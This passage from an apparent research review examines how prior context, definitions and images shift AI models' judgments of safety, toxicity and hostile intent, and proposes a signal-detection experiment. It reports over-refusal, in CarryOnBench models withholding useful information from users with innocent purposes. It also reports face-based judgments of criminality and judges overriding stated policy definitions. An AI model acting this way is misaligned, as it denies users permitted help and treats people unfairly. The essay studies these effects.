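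Irrelevant notes, made by shuffling the notes between requests, left F1 almost unchanged. This is compatible with the history effects in AMEL because the two kinds of context are very different. An irrelevant note explained a word that wasn't in the request, while AMEL's histories contained verdicts on similar items, in the same format as the next answer. Temkit's factual questions, which were more like the irrelevant notes, also had a much smaller effect than those verdicts. Some verdicts did change after irrelevant notes, but F1 can stay the same if as many improve as get worse.

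### Changing what counts as unsafe

The evidence for fixed judgments is stronger when the definition of unsafe content changes. The standard definition in the same work covered five kinds of content, such as self-harm and sexual content, and treated neutral information about them as safe. One variant made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of the five subjects unsafe, including the question "Where can I find resources on self-harm?"

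On the multilingual requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts under the new definitions, but should have changed more than 15%. The researchers call the share of verdicts that change with the definition "steerability". Removing the standard definition barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the judges had been applying a similar definition learned in training.

The judges could follow a strange rule if it had nothing to do with their safety training. When the definition made only ball sports unsafe, most judges correctly labelled more than 95% of a set of texts about sports and other subjects. The researchers then applied the same rule to the multilingual requests. None of these mentioned sport, so all counted as safe, including ones that would normally be unsafe. Most judges still did well, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% wrong, which is a clear example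 of a trained judgment outweighing an instruction.

The word "unsafe" seems to be part of the cause. Steerability more than doubled when the researchers kept the definitions but asked for "category 1" or "category 2" without mentioning safety. Accuracy under the new definitions also improved in eight of ten comparisons, in one case from 57.5% to 68.1%. But in another case it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing, so changing more verdicts doesn't always make a judge more accurate. The word "hostile" might have a similar effect on judgments of intent, but these experiments didn't test it.

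A change of policy has affected other judges much more strongly. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested four models that judged whether AI agents had acted safely, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". The lenient policy covered the same risks but used weaker wording, such as "should avoid" instead of "must not".

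The choice of cases may explain much of the difference. Half of the 300 cases that Weng and colleagues drew from their main dataset had human labels that differed under strict and lenient standards, so a change of policy could change many borderline verdicts. It may also be easier to get a model to relax a familiar rule than to treat neutral information about self-harm as unsafe.

The same judges sometimes changed their verdicts when the policy's wording changed but its meaning didn't. This rewording changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than repeating an identical prompt did. A judge can therefore respond too little to one kind of change and too much to another.

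### Models' own definitions of toxicity

A message can also be toxic by one definition and not by another. "You are awful at this" might break an online game's rules because it insults another player, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't attack a protected group. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) give this example in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, a short account of their research at the California Institute of Technology.

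The full study, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), tested nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, on five datasets of messages from social media, games, news comments and forums. Each dataset had its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. The researchers asked each model what makes content toxic, and used software to score how close its explanation was in meaning to the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to label the messages more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after removing differences between datasets. Models therefore seem to rely partly on their own idea of toxicity, although a correlation can't prove it.

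The definition in the prompt still affected the models' judgments, however. When Casanova and colleagues replaced it with another dataset's narrow definition, which required an attack on an identity group, the models labelled too few messages toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points. The broadest definitions made them label too many, by 9 to 13 points. The models' stated confidence didn't show whether a definition was right for the task, since it averaged between 85% and 91% under the borrowed definitions and 87% when the prompt contained no definition.

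These changes seem to be mostly in how readily the models answer "toxic". Their ability to tell toxic messages from harmless ones changed much less. The probability that a model scores a random toxic message higher than a random harmless one averaged 0.868 with no definition, 0.864 with the right one and 0.849 with the wrong ones. A model can therefore change how many messages it flags while still misreading many of the same ones.

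The researchers also found that a new prompt corrected a model's initial error 34.8% of the time, but only 20.8% when the model's stated confidence had been above 90%. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge* (2024), an earlier paper on recognising emotions in text, similarly found that examples often failed to override a model's expectations, especially in larger models. Size had no such consistent effect in the newer study, where Mistral-Small-24B corrected 44% of its errors and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected only 31%.

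The 34.8% figure is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. It combines prompts that gave the right definition with prompts that deliberately gave a wrong one, so it doesn't show how well correct instructions work. Some of the errors may also be mistakes in the human labels, in which case a confident model would have been correct to keep its answer.

Another test was more like a conversation. Over three turns, the models received labelled examples, then the correct definition, and finally a request to reconsider, with their earlier answers still in the context. By the end, they had corrected 18.7% of a sample of their errors, and 8.5% of those made with high confidence. The low figures may reflect fixed judgments from training. They may also reflect a tendency to repeat answers already in the context, as the second view predicts. Repeating the test without the earlier answers would help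 distinguish the two explanations.

### When the history is about the people

*Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on intent. A mother who tells her daughter "You should spend more time at home with me" could be grieving or trying to control her. The researchers used GPT-4 to write arguments between relatives, friends and partners, each with two backstories, one that made a chosen character look better and one that made them look worse.

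People who received the negative backstory judged that character's intentions towards the other person to be more negative, by 0.65 standard deviations. This is a context shift in intent attribution, though in human judges. The researchers didn't ask the models about intent. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro how problematic each turn was, and compared the answers with those of people who had the same backstory. With negative backstories, the F1 scores, here multiplied by 100, were these:

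| Model | Dialogue only | Dialogue and backstory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.3 | 37.4 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that models often fail to adjust their assessments to the backstory. But if Llama 4 had ignored the backstory, its score would have stayed about the same. The 15-point fall shows that the backstory changed many of its answers and made them less like people's. The F1 score doesn't show whether Llama 4 found too many turns problematic or too few, but in either case it responded to the context and used it badly. Positive backstories raised all three scores slightly, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

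### Recovery from a suspicious first reading

A fixed hostile reading would do the most harm when the model disregards a user's good explanation. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built CarryOnBench to test this. It contains 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and later explains that the question is for a marketing course.

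For each request, the researchers made a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the innocent purpose without enabling harm. Utility is the share of the checklist that a model provides. It doesn't measure attributed intent directly, but a model that has stopped suspecting the user should provide more. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, took part in simulated conversations of several turns. In some of these the user explained the purpose, while in others the user only complained, repeated the question in other words, or said things like "I see, okay." The averages over the 14 models were:

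| What the model received | Average utility | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone, one reply | 24% | 10.5–37.6% |
| The request and its purpose, one reply | 53% | 25.2–72.1% |
| Several turns without an explanation | 35% | 15.3–49.6% |
| Several turns with an explanation | 60% | 37.0–75.2% |

The first two rows show that the models had much of the information but withheld it when the purpose was unclear. The last two show that an explanation can still help after a poor start. If the models' first judgment of intent had been fixed, explaining the purpose would have added little to what they gave after complaints and repeated questions.

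Thirteen of the 14 models provided more information over a conversation that included an explanation than in a single reply to a request that stated the purpose at the start. The exception, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 66.3% over the conversation and 67.6% in the single reply. Zheng and colleagues suggest that accumulated context can work better than stating the purpose upfront. But the conversation's score counts items from every turn, while the other score covers only one reply. After the first turn, a typical reply in these conversations provided only 31% to 33% of the checklist. The result therefore shows that models can make up for a poor start over several replies, but not that a late explanation is better than an early one. A fair comparison would state the purpose at the start and then continue for the same number of turns.

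A more informative reply also doesn't prove that a model has changed its reading of the original request. A user might follow the question about impersonation by asking how parody accounts are normally set up, and a model could answer that safer question while still treating the first one as suspicious. The best evidence against this explanation comes from turns in which the user gave a reason without asking the question again. Replies to those turns provided 16.4 points more of the checklist than the model's average reply, the largest increase for any kind of turn. Replies to complaints about a refusal were 7.1 points below average. The models responded more to reasons than to pressure, as we would expect if they use context as evidence.

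#### The cost in harmful replies

Recovery came with more harmful content. GPT-5.2 scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. A conversation counted as harmful if any reply scored 4 or more. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of harmful conversations rose from 7.9% after the first reply to 12.2% by the end of conversations with an explanation. For Qwen3-Next-80B, which provided the most useful information, it rose from 9.4% to 65.0%.

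Some of this increase would have happened even in conversations without an explanation, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to write a harmful reply. Qwen3-Next-80B's average score for its worst reply rose from 1.5 to 3.3 without an explanation and to 3.9 with one. The scoring instructions also contained no separate statement of the user's innocent purpose. GPT-5.2 may therefore have penalised some replies that were suitable for a marketing student, because the original request still looked harmful.

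CarryOnBench can count every useful item as an improvement because the researchers made sure that the users' purposes were innocent. A deployed model can't verify a user's purpose, and someone who wants to defraud people can also claim to be taking a marketing course. Such a claim is weak evidence by the Bayesian standard, so a model that remains somewhat cautious afterward may be updating appropriately rather than sticking to its first reading.

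## Ambiguous images and faces

Pictures can be ambiguous, just as messages can. A man photographed at night with his hand on the door of a parked car might be the owner or a thief. Ten earlier turns about car theft could change how a model interprets what he is doing. Several experiments show that words can change what a model reports about a picture, but nearly all the experiments on threat vary the person's face rather than the conversation.

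### How words reach a picture

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) describe in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* how a typical multimodal model combines images and text. An encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. An adapter then converts these lists into the form the language model uses for text, so the image becomes a run of tokens in the same sequence as the words.

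A model's representation of an image can depend on text that comes before the image but not on text that comes after it, because each token can draw only on earlier tokens. The representation of a photo sent after ten turns of conversation can therefore depend on those turns. A question asked after the image can still affect which parts of the representation the model uses in its answer. Liu and colleagues found that putting text before an image made the image tokens more useful for three visual tasks, including finding the object that a phrase describes.

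Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put questions before pictures of coloured shapes and found that the model's internal representations marked the shapes the question was about. Artificially adding this mark to the representation of a blue cross could make Qwen2.5-VL-7B count the cross as a green shape. Text that picked out one object by its position also strengthened the model's representation of that object's colour and shape, while representations of colours and shapes missing from the picture stayed near zero. But none of those prompts named a missing colour, so the result doesn't show whether a false description could make the model represent something that isn't in the picture.

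### Ducks, rabbits and Easter

A bistable image has two valid readings that exclude each other. The best-known example is a drawing that looks like a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few words could make a model favour one reading. The famous drawing may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also generated 50 new duck-rabbit images. Their main tests used five models from the open-weight LLaVA family.

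They asked each model to list every animal in the image, started its answer with "I see a", and measured the probabilities of the next word. Some requests also included a cue, such as the first letter ("It starts with 'r'") or a hint at the meaning ("It's Easter").

Both kinds of cue moved the answer towards the cued animal, and the letter cues had the larger effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letter cues raised the probability of the cued animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on the generated images, but to only 0.03 to 0.05 when the picture showed only the other animal. The cues therefore influenced which of the supported readings the model gave, but hardly ever produced one the image didn't support. Outside the LLaVA family, the strongest letter cue changed the probability of "rabbit" by roughly 0.1 to 0.4 in three models and by less than 0.01 in a fourth, SmolVLM.

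A letter cue differs from ordinary context because it restricts which word the model should write as well as hinting at what the picture shows. Given a "d" cue and a picture of a rabbit, LLaVA-1.5-7B shifted towards "deer", "dog" and "donkey". It was evidently following the letter rather than seeing a duck, which may also explain some of the cue's effect on ambiguous images. The hint "It's Easter" is closer to an ordinary earlier remark. It shifted models towards the rabbit, which people are also more likely to see at Easter, but hints like this had weaker effects that varied more between models.

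"It's not Easter" didn't reverse the effect, although we would expect it to remove or reverse the effect if context worked through sound inference. Other denials, such as "not avian", often pushed the answer the opposite way, so the models weren't just ignoring the word "not". The Easter result looks more like an association between two words than a conclusion about the picture. Similarly, telling a model that nobody has reported thefts nearby might not make the man at the car look more innocent, though no one has tested this.

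The cues probably didn't change how the models represented the image, since LLaVA models receive the image before the text. Takatsuki and colleagues also tested whether the cue made the model use different parts of the image, but this explained only about 3% of the cue's effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most of the change happened as the model processed the text. If the image came later in a conversation, the earlier words could also affect the image tokens, as they did in Song and colleagues' experiments, so the total effect might be larger.

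All of this happened within single messages. People's reading of a bistable image also depends on how they last read it. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest testing for this in models by rotating a duck-rabbit step by step in one direction and then in the other, but they did not run the experiment. If the switch between duck and rabbit came at a different angle each way, the earlier answers would be influencing the later ones.

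### When text overrides the picture

A duck-rabbit image can be seen as either animal, so a model that follows a text cue toward one of them makes no mistake. But following the text is an error when the picture clearly shows something else. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, gave models a picture and a caption with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The text alone suggests volleyball, while in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball.

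The researchers measured how strongly the text favours the wrong word:

linguistic prior = P(wrong word | text) / [P(wrong word | text) + P(right word | text)]

If a model assigns "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 from the text alone and "soccer" 0.02, the prior is 0.60/0.62, or about 0.97. A conversation about car theft might produce a similar prior for the photo of the man by making "stealing" a likely word before the image is shown. All five models tested produced more wrong completions when the prior was stronger.

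To find out where the errors arose, the researchers asked separate questions about each picture. When Gemma 3 4B kept the wrong word despite the image, it still usually answered "yes" correctly when asked whether the picture showed soccer (92.9%) and whether the women were playing it (87.5%). But when asked about the misleading alternative, whether the women were playing volleyball, it correctly answered "no" only 16.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% when it had used the image to correct its guess. A tendency to answer "yes" may explain part of the low score, but it wouldn't by itself explain the difference between the two sets of pictures.

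Models that answered all these questions correctly usually completed the caption correctly too. Their accuracy was between 92.6% and 98.3% when the linguistic prior was below 0.99, and between 89.9% and 95.6% when it was higher. Text can override evidence a model has recognised, but it seldom did in these tests. Fang and colleagues add that the problem is becoming harder to detect in stronger models using simple conflicts between text and image. They recommend next testing models on incomplete or ambiguous images, which are also the ones that matter for judging intent.

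*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much stronger effect from a blunter test. Seven models were shown a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written across it and asked to name the animal. Six answered "Dog" in all 50 trials. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "Cat" 12 times in English and never in Chinese. Here a word did produce a reading the drawing didn't support. However, the word was part of the picture, so a model could treat it as a label, and a detailed photograph of a cat might have been harder to override.

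#### The model's own earlier answers

Two experiments come closer to an ordinary conversation. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about videos. When users listed all the clues in one message, the models kept 97.0% of the accuracy they had when the clues were in ordinary prose. When the same clues arrived over several turns, the models kept 75.2%, although the video remained available throughout.

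The models' own earlier replies caused a substantial share of the loss, and wrong early answers biased later ones. The replies also made the models less responsive to the video. Greying out the frames that contained the evidence changed the answers less when the earlier replies were still in the context. Removing those replies restored sensitivity to the frames in all seven models tested this way.

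*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) reports a similar effect for still images. Five small open-weight models made more false claims about a picture when the earlier dialogue was in their context, an increase of 11.7 percentage points on one measure. They tended to repeat and extend what they had already said instead of describing new parts of the image.

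These results fit the view that models follow earlier patterns, and they suggest how a hostile reading of a photo could persist. If an early answer describes the man as breaking into the car, the model may give less weight to the key in his hand when it answers a later question about the key. An early harmless reading could persist in the same way. However, both experiments measured factual accuracy, not judgments about what people in the pictures intended.

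### Judging character from a face

People readily judge strangers as trustworthy or threatening from their faces, but those judgments have little or no basis in fact. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, tested whether models do the same. They ran 13 experiments, seven on GPT-4o and two each on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with nearly 8,000 trials in total.

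Most of the experiments used computer-generated faces from earlier research, which had identified the features that make people rate a face as trustworthy or competent and had produced versions of each face with those features made stronger or weaker. In each trial, the model had to choose between two versions that differed by 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations in those features. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the face that people's ratings would predict. Guessing would give 50%.

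| What GPT-4o judged | 2 SD apart | 4 SD apart | 6 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 53.0% | 68.0% | 97.0% |
| Related traits, such as "aggressive" and "warm" | 56.9% | 71.7% | 91.4% |
| Likelihood of serious crimes | 52.8% | 62.2% | 91.1% |

The crimes in the last row were serial killing, human trafficking and running a Ponzi scheme. GPT-4o picked out a likely murderer from a face almost as readily as it picked out a selfish person. It also chose monkeys that people had rated as "nice" as the more trustworthy ones 66% of the time, so it probably had not just memorised ratings of particular faces.

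These percentages don't measure the probability the model assigned to the crimes. It had to pick one of two faces, and its instructions were to rely on its instincts if it was uncertain. A model that assigned one man a one-in-a-million chance of being a serial killer and the other a slightly smaller chance could choose the first every time. The experiment therefore shows which face the model judged worse, but not whether it would call either man dangerous if it could answer "neither".

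The researchers tested the newer models only on competence, not on murder or fraud, and found that the bias hadn't disappeared. The newer models chose the more competent-looking face 89% to 96% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. When the researchers asked whom to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund or who should manage their retirement savings, the newer models favoured that face in 87% to 97% of trials, compared with 75% for GPT-4o.

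The comparison with people also covers only judgments of competence. Lehr and colleagues estimated from people's ratings of the same faces that people would choose the expected face about 63% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. In a second comparison, GPT-4o rated some of the faces on a nine-point scale. The features explained 81% of the variation in its ratings and under 4% of the variation in people's. Part of that gap probably arises because people disagree with each other about faces, while repeated answers from one model are more like one person rating the same face many times. The researchers describe the comparisons as demonstrations and say it is unclear how much of the difference reflects greater bias and how much reflects more uniform answers.

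Nothing in these experiments varied the prior context. They show a starting tendency, in other words what a model brings to a face before any conversation. But a starting tendency affects what context does afterwards. Suppose that a model gives a hostile reading a probability of 10% for one man at the car and 20% for another, only because of their faces. If the earlier conversation has a likelihood ratio of 4, Bayes' rule raises those figures to 31% and 50%. The unfair gap grows from 10 points to 19 even though the model has used the conversation correctly. (The numbers are invented.)

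Other studies of faces have the same limitation. In *Beauty and the Bias* (2025), models chose between pairs of words for a pictured person. In one set of results, they chose "friendly" over "hostile" 77% of the time for the more attractive version of a face and 61% of the time for the less attractive one. They nearly always chose "calm" over "raging" for both versions. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) asks models which of two edited faces they would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. *FairLens* (2026) includes the most direct question, whether the person in the image looks like a threat.

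Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, varied the words that accompany a face. They asked four open-weight models what a person would feel in situations such as a former friend spreading rumours. The prompt identified the person by a racial label, a photo with a neutral expression, or both. With labels alone, the models chose anger about 40% more often for Black people than for Asian people. The differences between groups were smaller with photos alone and fell in between with both. The models could usually identify race from the photos (77% accuracy on average), so they seem to have recognised it but used it less than when it was given as a label. A few words about a person may therefore influence a model more than the person's face does. However, expecting someone to feel angry isn't the same as thinking they mean harm.

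### Aggressive avatars

*Kiss up, Kick down* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) linked judgments of aggressive appearance to a model's own behaviour. The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku rate 5,185 fantasy avatars from 1 (least aggressive) to 7 (most aggressive). GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.87 with the average of ten people's ratings, and Haiku's at 0.84. Both models and people gave higher ratings to avatars with weapons, visible teeth or black clothing, and lower ratings to those with smiles or white clothing.

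Haiku ranked the avatars much as people did but rated them more aggressive overall. Its average rating was 5.17, compared with 3.92 from people and 3.99 from GPT-4o. If Haiku had to answer yes or no, its criterion for calling an avatar aggressive might therefore be too low.

The researchers then assigned each model an avatar as its own appearance and had it bargain over how to split a sum of money. When their avatar looked more aggressive, both models claimed more for themselves and were also more likely to accept an unfair offer. People with aggressive avatars are not more likely to accept one.

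In another round of games, each model had images of both players. GPT-4o claimed less from an aggressive-looking opponent. When its own avatar was the mildest, it claimed an average of $57.11 from an equally mild opponent and $51.77 from the most aggressive one. Overall, Haiku's claims didn't depend on the opponent's appearance, but they did after the opponent had rejected its previous offer. This is a rare case where an earlier event in the exchange seems to have changed how much an aggressive appearance mattered. However, the two players' appearances together explained only about 2% of the variation in Haiku's next claim. It's also unclear why a model would claim less, since it might expect a hostile response or simply be acting out a timid character.

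Later studies replace weapons and bared teeth with ordinary faces that differ in small steps, and they have models judge character and crime directly instead of inferring a judgment from bargaining. They also test pictures as context for text. In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), models continued the same neutral story alongside either an emotional or a neutral image, and the emotional image could make an uncertain scene joyful or sad. As in PsySET, the models were asked for this, because the instructions told them to imagine being a real person and to write with emotion.

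### What no study has combined

The studies that vary what a model has in its context and the studies that measure perceived threat hardly overlap:

| Work | What varied besides the picture | What the model had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Takatsuki and colleagues | A cue in the same message | The name of an animal |
| *The Cost of Conversation* | Earlier turns and replies | Factual answers about a video |
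| Kamruzzaman and colleagues | A racial label in the same message | A person's emotion |
| Sun and colleagues | Earlier moves in a game | Claims to a share of money |
| Lehr and colleagues | Nothing | A choice of the less trustworthy or more criminal face |
| *Beauty and the Bias* | Nothing | A choice between "friendly" and "hostile" |

None of these studies gives a model a hostile or neutral conversation and then asks what the person in an ambiguous picture intends. We can't infer the answer by combining their findings either, because developers train models to avoid harmful judgments of people, and that training could make context affect the answer "thief" much less than the answer "rabbit". Lehr and colleagues had to choose their three crimes from a larger set because GPT-4o refused to answer some of the other questions.

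## An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment to separate the four views would have to change only the earlier conversation and then ask the model what someone intended. It could use photographs, such as the one of the man at the car, but messages are easier to match across conditions.

### Five conversations before the same message

Suppose a model reviews messages between employees of several companies. The item is "I know where you park," sent by a man named Martin. The experiment puts one of five things before it:

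- **Fresh context:** no earlier messages.
- **Neutral history:** ten messages about meeting rooms and deliveries.
- **Sad history:** ten messages of the same length about a colleague's death, with no threats or blame.
- **Hostile history, unrelated people:** ten messages in which Peter, at another company, threatens someone.
- **Hostile history, same person:** the same ten messages, but with Martin as the sender.

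The last two histories contain the same threats, so any difference in the model's judgments after them must come from who sent the threats. The neutral history shows how a conversation affects the judgment when it contains nothing upsetting. It is needed because balanced histories changed models' answers considerably in AMEL.

The table shows the probability of "hostile" that each view might predict for Martin's message. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern in each column matters.

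| What comes first | Context adds hostility | Models follow patterns | Sound inference | Fixed judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Neutral history | 10% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Sad history | 18% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Hostile, unrelated people | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Hostile, same person | 57% | 25% | 31% | 10% |

The 31% for sound inference is the warranted figure from the earlier example, where the sender's own threats had a likelihood ratio of 4. In the first column, sad material doubles the odds of hostility and threats triple them, on top of anything the model correctly infers about Martin. A model that only follows patterns reacts to the threats regardless of who sent them, while a model with a fixed judgment reacts to neither the threats nor their sender.

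Real models will probably show a mixture. A model that both follows patterns and learns from Martin's threats could reach 25% and 57% in the last two rows, as the first view predicts. Only the sad history would then distinguish the two explanations, and it would not do so if threats make a model more prone to hostile readings but sadness doesn't. A sixth condition with a friendly history would help because pattern-following, unlike the first view, predicts fewer hostile readings after friendly messages.

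#### Keeping the histories comparable

A chat history also contains the model's own replies. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones differently depending on the model, release and system prompt. The experimenter should therefore write the replies, such as "Message received," and keep them the same in every history. A separate version could replace them with verdicts to measure how far the model copies its own answers.

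The experiment also has to give the model enough information to tell that Peter has nothing to do with Martin. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8 and the model inferred that competitors' prices had changed too. Similarly, a model might infer from Peter's threats that everyone in the data works somewhere violent. But if the prompt states the background outright, the model may give those facts too much weight. A line above every message with the sender's name and company would supply the information without drawing special attention to it. To check that the model distinguished the two men, the experimenter can afterwards ask it, in a separate run, who sent the threats.

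The 31% depends on knowing how informative Martin's threats are, and with realistic messages nobody does. One solution is to state a figure. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this with six small open-weight models that judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. An ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" for every text by

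ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The models moved by less than this before they were trained as assistants, and most moved by more afterwards. If the same happens with judgments of intent, a chatbot could overreact to Martin's record without being affected by Peter's. The experiment should report that overreaction separately from a rise after strangers' threats.

### What to ask the model

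The experimenter could ask for a rating of intent, as the AIHQ does on its six-point scale. These ratings are easy to compare with human ratings, but a model may use the scale differently from people, and the labels on the scale can affect its answers. A forced choice between "hostile" and "harmless" is simpler, but the model can't answer that the message is unclear. A free-text question about why Martin wrote the message shows which innocent explanations the model gives, but someone has to score the answers.

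Answer probabilities are the best main measure because they show a shift even when the verdict stays the same. They can also be compared directly with Bayes' rule. Under that rule, threats with a likelihood ratio of 4 should add ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds, whether the starting probability was 10% or 50%.

The experiment could copy Laubrock's procedure almost unchanged. Laubrock scored each text by the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers. Each model judged every text twice, once with the answer options in each order, and Laubrock averaged the two scores. If a model gave the two permitted answers less than 30% of its total probability, Laubrock left that condition out of the main comparisons, since most of the probability was on other responses.

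A model can also write a different answer from the one its first-word probabilities favor, so the experimenter should collect some written answers as well. Free-text explanations for a sample of items would help show why a judgment changed.

*Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compare models with people on this kind of material. In the study, 48 students and 12 models rated 24 everyday scenes in which one person helps another, each written in several matched versions. The models responded to the urgency of the need about as strongly as the students did, or more strongly. But the students rated gratitude 0.76 points higher on a five-point scale when they imagined receiving the help than when they imagined giving it, while for the models this difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.73. Agreement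 with people on one feature of a scene didn't guarantee agreement on another, so a model could match people's judgments of Martin's message in a fresh context and still react very differently to the history than people do.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Ambiguous messages have no correct answer, so they can't show whether a history made the model better or worse at recognising hostility. The experiment also needs clearly hostile messages, such as "Report me and I'll slash your tyres," and clearly harmless ones, such as "Your parcel is next to your car." People should agree on which messages are hostile, but the messages should be hard enough that the model sometimes makes mistakes.

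A hit is a hostile message that the model calls hostile, and a false alarm is a harmless message that it calls hostile. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two rates into two measures:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the model can't distinguish hostile messages from harmless ones, and higher values mean it distinguishes them better. A negative c means it leans towards answering "hostile", and a positive c means it leans towards "harmless".

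Say that a model has 80% hits and 20% false alarms after a neutral history, and 90% hits and 34% false alarms after a hostile one:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral history | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | −(0.84 − 0.84)/2 = 0 |
| Hostile history | 90% | 34% | 1.28 + 0.41 = 1.69 | −(1.28 − 0.41)/2 ≈ −0.43 |

The hostile history leaves the model's sensitivity unchanged but makes it more likely to label a message hostile. Hits alone would make the model look more perceptive. Overall accuracy would also be misleading, because it falls only from 80% to 78% with equal numbers of hostile and harmless messages. If the model had improved, false alarms would have fallen as hits rose. For example, with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, d′ would be 2.56 and c would still be 0.

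But a lower criterion may be justified. If a history multiplies the odds of hostility by L, an ideal judge's criterion should change by −ln(L)/d′. For Martin's own threats, with L = 4, that is −1.39/1.69, or about −0.82, so a fall of 0.43 would be about half of what the evidence warranted. After Peter's threats, L is 1, so the criterion shouldn't move and the same fall would be an error. The model would be treating a stranger's threats as if they doubled the odds of hostility.

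#### Evidence that context moves the criterion

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures in an experiment with a similar structure. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts and counted refusals. The type of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in criterion that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the variation in sensitivity. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under prompts that emphasised refusing than under prompts that emphasised answering.

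We would expect that when the prompts themselves tell a model to refuse or to answer, but a quarrel between strangers contains no such instruction. The result also concerns refusal, which doesn't require judging the user's aims. And the evidence is limited for the three strongest models, which each received only 28 to 30 requests. But the experiment shows that a change in context can produce many more refusals without making a model much better at telling which requests are unsafe.

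#### Complications

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with similar accuracy can behave very differently. On a test of when to use a software tool, two models scored 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely used the tool and the other used it most of the time. The paper also notes that a criterion calculated from yes/no labels depends on the mix of items in the test. A value of −0.43 therefore means little by itself, and only comparisons on the same items are safe.

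A criterion can also reflect a preference for one answer word. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions, so that "no" meant what "yes" had meant, and found that four of 16 models had seemed reluctant to act mostly because they preferred to answer "No". Reversing the question would reveal such a preference here too. Suppose c is 0.5 for "Is this message hostile?" and −0.1 for "Is this message harmless?", with "hostile" counted as the positive answer both times. The average, 0.2, is then the model's caution about calling messages hostile, and half the difference, 0.3, is its preference for "no".

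The formulas also assume that the model's evidence varies equally for hostile and harmless messages. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that this kind of assumption failed for three small models answering factual questions. If it fails here, a change in criterion alone can look like a change in sensitivity. If the variation were as unequal as was typical for the two chatbots Cacioli tested, a model with 80% hits and 20% false alarms might move to 86% and 34% after its criterion shifted toward "hostile". Its d′ would appear to fall from 1.68 to 1.51, although its evidence hadn't changed.

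Answer probabilities avoid this problem. The experimenter can use them to calculate how often a randomly chosen hostile message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, as Casanova and colleagues did for toxicity. The result doesn't depend on the model's threshold for calling a message hostile. Cacioli also found that changing the temperature altered both measures, so every condition needs the same temperature.

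### Items and experiments that models recognise

The AIHQ's vignettes are published, and a model may have been trained on them and on articles explaining what they measure. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four other questionnaires, covering personality, values and morality. The models were very good at identifying which trait an item measures, with an average F1 score of 0.94. Several could also choose answers that produced a requested score almost exactly.

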